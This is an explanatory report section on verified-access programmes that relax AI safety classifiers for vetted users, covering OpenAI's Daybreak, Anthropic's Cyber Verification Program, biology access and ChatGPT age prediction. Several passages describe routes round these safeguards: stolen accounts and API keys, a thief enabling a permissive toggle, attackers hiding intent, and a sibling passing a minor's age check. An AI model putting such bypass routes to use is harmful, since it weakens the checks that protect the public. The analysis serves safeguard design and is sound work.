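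In May 2025, Anthropic was already letting some users with a legitimate business need use its models without its new weapons classifiers, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was genuine, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its systems. Anthropic also hired outside firms to watch for leaked API keys (the credentials that software uses to reach a model), and in particular for markets selling keys from exempt organisations.

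### One approval, many requests

In the worked example where a harmful request did as much damage as 20 wrong blocks, harmless users had to override at least 3.8 times as often as malicious ones. If half of harmless users and 2% of malicious users get through verification, the ratio is 25, far higher than an override button could achieve.

But approval also covers everything the account does afterwards. If each approved attacker starts sending ten times as many dangerous requests while honest users' behavior stays the same, the harm rises tenfold and the effective ratio drops from 25 to 2.5. The company therefore has to monitor approved accounts and be ready to withdraw access. For the most severe harms, where the required ratio was about 1,900, even 25 is far too low, so some blocks should stay in place for verified users too.

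Verified access suits people whose requests are regularly blocked for the same reason. It does little for a nurse with one urgent question about sedation, unless the hospital applied for access months earlier.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its scheme for security work in February 2026 and has since made it part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone about to fix the code or attack it.

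OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approval changed the product's responses in May. A user asked for working code to demonstrate a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary user, the product either flagged the chat and linked to the application page or declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding affected versions. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It still declined a request to try the exploit on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, complied. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable.

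By late November OpenAI had two tiers, and the effect of each depended on the model.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Intended work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking fixes | Advanced authorised attack tests and vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
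| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard limits | Fewer refusals |
| Specialist cyber models | No access | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

A verified individual therefore gets looser limits only on older models. OpenAI says it is working to extend them to Astra for Blue users.

Individuals must be adults with a paid plan. The verification company Persona checks their government ID, and OpenAI considers other signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations describe their security team, the work they plan and the account they will use. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which a newcomer may find hard to show.

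Members also need a passkey, a login credential that replaces a password, stored on a physical security key that nobody can copy. OpenAI announced that this rule applies to individuals from 1 September 2026, though its help page gives existing members until 1 October. According to Biometric Update, the ID check ties a real person to the account once, and the passkey protects the account at each later login.

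In Codex, an approved user gets looser limits only by switching on a Daybreak toggle, which is off by default, before sending a request. This is a sensible design because the standard limits still apply to the user's everyday work, including any mistakes an agent makes in it. But a thief who gets into the account could switch the toggle on.

Users without approval get the standard refusals, and OpenAI may send a risky request to a fallback model. Verified users can still have requests refused or rerouted. Nobody may use Daybreak to test systems without permission, and businesses can't pass their looser limits on to customers. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would also keep blocking attempts to steal login details and deploy malware.

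People OpenAI refuses have little recourse. Some can try the identity check again, but support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed access from some Blue members because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back. A company that makes such a mistake should restore access before asking for any missing evidence, unless it has a specific reason to distrust the member.

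### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic divides its programme into three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to incidents | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids |
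| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's strongest public model that lacks Fable's strict cybersecurity blocks. An independent researcher can therefore get looser limits on a newer model from Anthropic than from OpenAI.

An individual shows a government ID and describes their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. The higher tiers require much more evidence about the work itself. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide proof of the company's security programme and of the team's skills, such as a professional certificate or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can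 qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of a recent job.

This evidence is more useful than proof of identity because it shows the applicant already does the work they want help with. A criminal would also need some time to build it up. Anthropic prefers links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

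Some activities stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. Anthropic also forbids any request with "stated malicious intent", though an attacker can avoid that rule by hiding their intent. Approval doesn't loosen the biology safeguards.

Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse, and people review some of the automated flags. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and organisations that don't qualify for a higher tier may get a lower one in the meantime.

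### Biologists wait longer

Both companies give biologists fewer ways to get looser limits. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was setting up a programme with the US government to let life scientists use its Mythos-class models for research, and that it had enrolled the first participants. Other professional biologists had to keep using the weaker Opus models. Anthropic also told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

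OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

Starting with institutions makes sense when one bad approval could help somebody make a weapon. A university can confirm what a laboratory is working on and who supervises it, while a lone researcher may have nobody to vouch for them. The company would learn very little about the work or its supervision from an ID check alone, so a biology programme can't grow as quickly as one that accepts passports and selfies.

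### ChatGPT's guess about age

The most common kind of verified access is based on age rather than profession. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has predicted whether each consumer account belongs to someone under 18, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age.

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system takes into account the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. Its prediction can also change, so it may suddenly move someone who has used the adult version for months to the teenage one.

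A user judged to be under 18 keeps their account but gets no sexual or violent roleplay and less content that shows graphic violence or promotes extreme dieting or risky viral challenges.

To get the adult version back, the user takes a live selfie or uploads a government ID through Persona. Some countries require both. At the January launch, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to do this. OpenAI now says on its help page that verification isn't available to every account, although adults moved out of the adult version by an updated prediction can verify at any time.

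According to press reports, the system also made the opposite mistake, classing about 12% of minors as adults, which was a serious weakness for the adult mode that OpenAI later shelved. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 of a million accounts belong to minors and that the system classes 5% of adults as minors.

| | Treated as an adult | Treated as a minor |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 adults | 855,000 | 45,000 |
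| 100,000 minors | 12,000 | 88,000 |

About a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults. They know about the mistake and want it fixed, so a selfie check works well for them. If four fifths of them verify, only 9,000 remain in the teenage version. The 12,000 minors in the adult version have no reason to report the error, and many would be pleased with it. An override can therefore correct only false positives, because only the people affected by those come forward.

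OpenAI could find the misclassified minors by asking everyone for identification, but it would have to check 867,000 people to find the 12,000. It could also lower the threshold for treating someone as a minor, which would move more adults into the teenage version and send more of them to Persona. Less intrusive remedies include updating the prediction as the account is used, giving parents controls, and keeping the most important protections on for adults too.

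OpenAI also stops predicting an account's age after an adult verifies, so a teenager who persuades an older brother to take the selfie could keep the adult version for good. OpenAI could occasionally predict the age again and ask for another selfie only if there is strong evidence that the user is a minor. This would catch some of these cases, but it would also annoy adults who thought they had finished verifying.

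### Privacy

Many people don't want to show a passport to use a chatbot. For age checks, OpenAI says that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users can cover the ID number in the photograph. These limits reduce the damage from a leak, but users still have to trust a second company with their ID or selfie for up to a week, and OpenAI learns their age or an estimate of it.

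Users can decline the age check and stay in the teenage version. That makes the check easier to defend than a compulsory one, but a novelist who needs help with a violent scene has little choice.

For security professionals, the monitoring may be a bigger concern than the ID check. Their conversations can contain unpublished flaws in a client's software, and a stored copy would be valuable to a thief. AI companies want to keep the data because they need to see conversations to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes keeping the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, while still letting Anthropic check for misuse. Anthropic developed the proposal with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. It is meant for organisations, so an independent researcher still has to let the AI company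 keep the data.

### People who can't get verified

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promises clear, objective criteria so that legitimate defenders "large and small" can qualify. But its rules exclude some people for reasons that have little to do with how trustworthy they are. Daybreak isn't available in every region, a 17-year-old can't join, and nobody can pass the identity check without an acceptable ID. Individuals also have to pay for a plan and own a suitable security key, and they can lose approval if their account no longer has one registered.

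Freelance testers can get the lower tier from either company, but the higher tiers are for organisations. A freelancer with a client's written permission may still be doing the same work as a tester at a large firm.

The companies could reply that the lower tiers cover most defensive work, and that an organisation can supervise its staff and answer for them. That is a reasonable argument for starting with organisations, but not for excluding freelancers permanently. A client or professional body could vouch for freelancers, and the company could limit their access to the systems named in a contract. People without documents are harder to help. A university or employer that knows them could enrol them under its own account, but not everyone has such a sponsor.

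### Insiders and stolen accounts

An organisation can pass every check and still employ someone who wants to misuse its access. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and a limited number of users, who must belong to the team named in the application. Both companies let administrators limit access to particular staff. These measures reduce the number of people who could do harm and make offenders easier to identify, but a determined employee with a clean record would pass them all.

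Exemptions inside an AI company need the same care. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Carefully vetting outside scientists achieves much less if the company leaves a far larger group unchecked.

Outsiders can also steal a verified account, which is more valuable than an ordinary one because its owner has already passed the checks. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. OpenAI's hardware key is a good defence against fake login pages because the victim has no password to type, but it can't stop malware on a computer where the user has already logged in.

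Software often connects with an API key rather than a personal login, and anyone who copies the key can use it. Anthropic makes organisations with Defense Access replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting keys in that tier from 15 December 2026. Organisations in the two higher tiers must already disable API keys. Someone who steals a key can do a lot of harm in seven days, so banning keys is an improvement.

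Strong protection can also lock out the rightful owner. A Daybreak member who loses every way of signing in has to use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. Without a recovery key, they may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the protection. This is inconvenient for members, but if staff could bypass the protection, criminals could trick them into doing it.

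### Identity and intent

Verification shows who somebody is, and sometimes what they do for a living, but not what they plan to do. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Campbell's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (2026) describes the disclosure as part of a large collection of misuse cases that Anthropic published. Whatever kind of accounts these scientists had, a degree in biology doesn't rule out dangerous work, and may make somebody better at it.

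Identity checks still help. Fewer malicious people will apply if they have to use their own names, since the company could report them to the police. Checking an applicant's profession is also useful, because an unverified claim stops being good evidence once attackers learn what to say. If the company confirms that an applicant has worked in a hospital's security team for five years, a request to analyse malware is much more likely to be part of the job.

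Neither reason applies much to a government. A state weapons programme can give its scientists real passports, real university posts and a real institution to vouch for them. Verification is therefore a much better safeguard against criminals who want to stay anonymous than against states, and a company has to look at what verified users ask for to catch the people it misses.

The company also has to judge permission separately for each target. A verified tester may have a contract to attack one company's website but not its competitor's. The tester's identity is the same in both cases, and the requests differ only in the address. Proof that the tester controls the website, or a signed list of permitted targets that the model can check, would help more than checking the tester's identity again.

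### What the companies haven't reported

OpenAI said in April that it was expanding trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Neither its guides to Daybreak nor Anthropic's programme page gives the number of applicants, the share approved or the number of verified users who later misused their access. Anthropic publishes target times for its decisions but not actual waiting times, and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak gives no target.

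OpenAI let two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, evaluate GPT-5.4-Cyber's abilities and safeguards. This is useful, but it doesn't test whether OpenAI approves the right people.

Nobody outside the companies can estimate m for verified users without figures on misuse, so the 2% used earlier is only a guess. Each company could publish how many applications it received in each tier, how many it approved and how many approvals it withdrew for misuse, without naming anyone. It could also review a random sample of approved accounts. Finding no misuse in about 3,000 of them would be strong evidence that the misuse rate was below one in 1,000.
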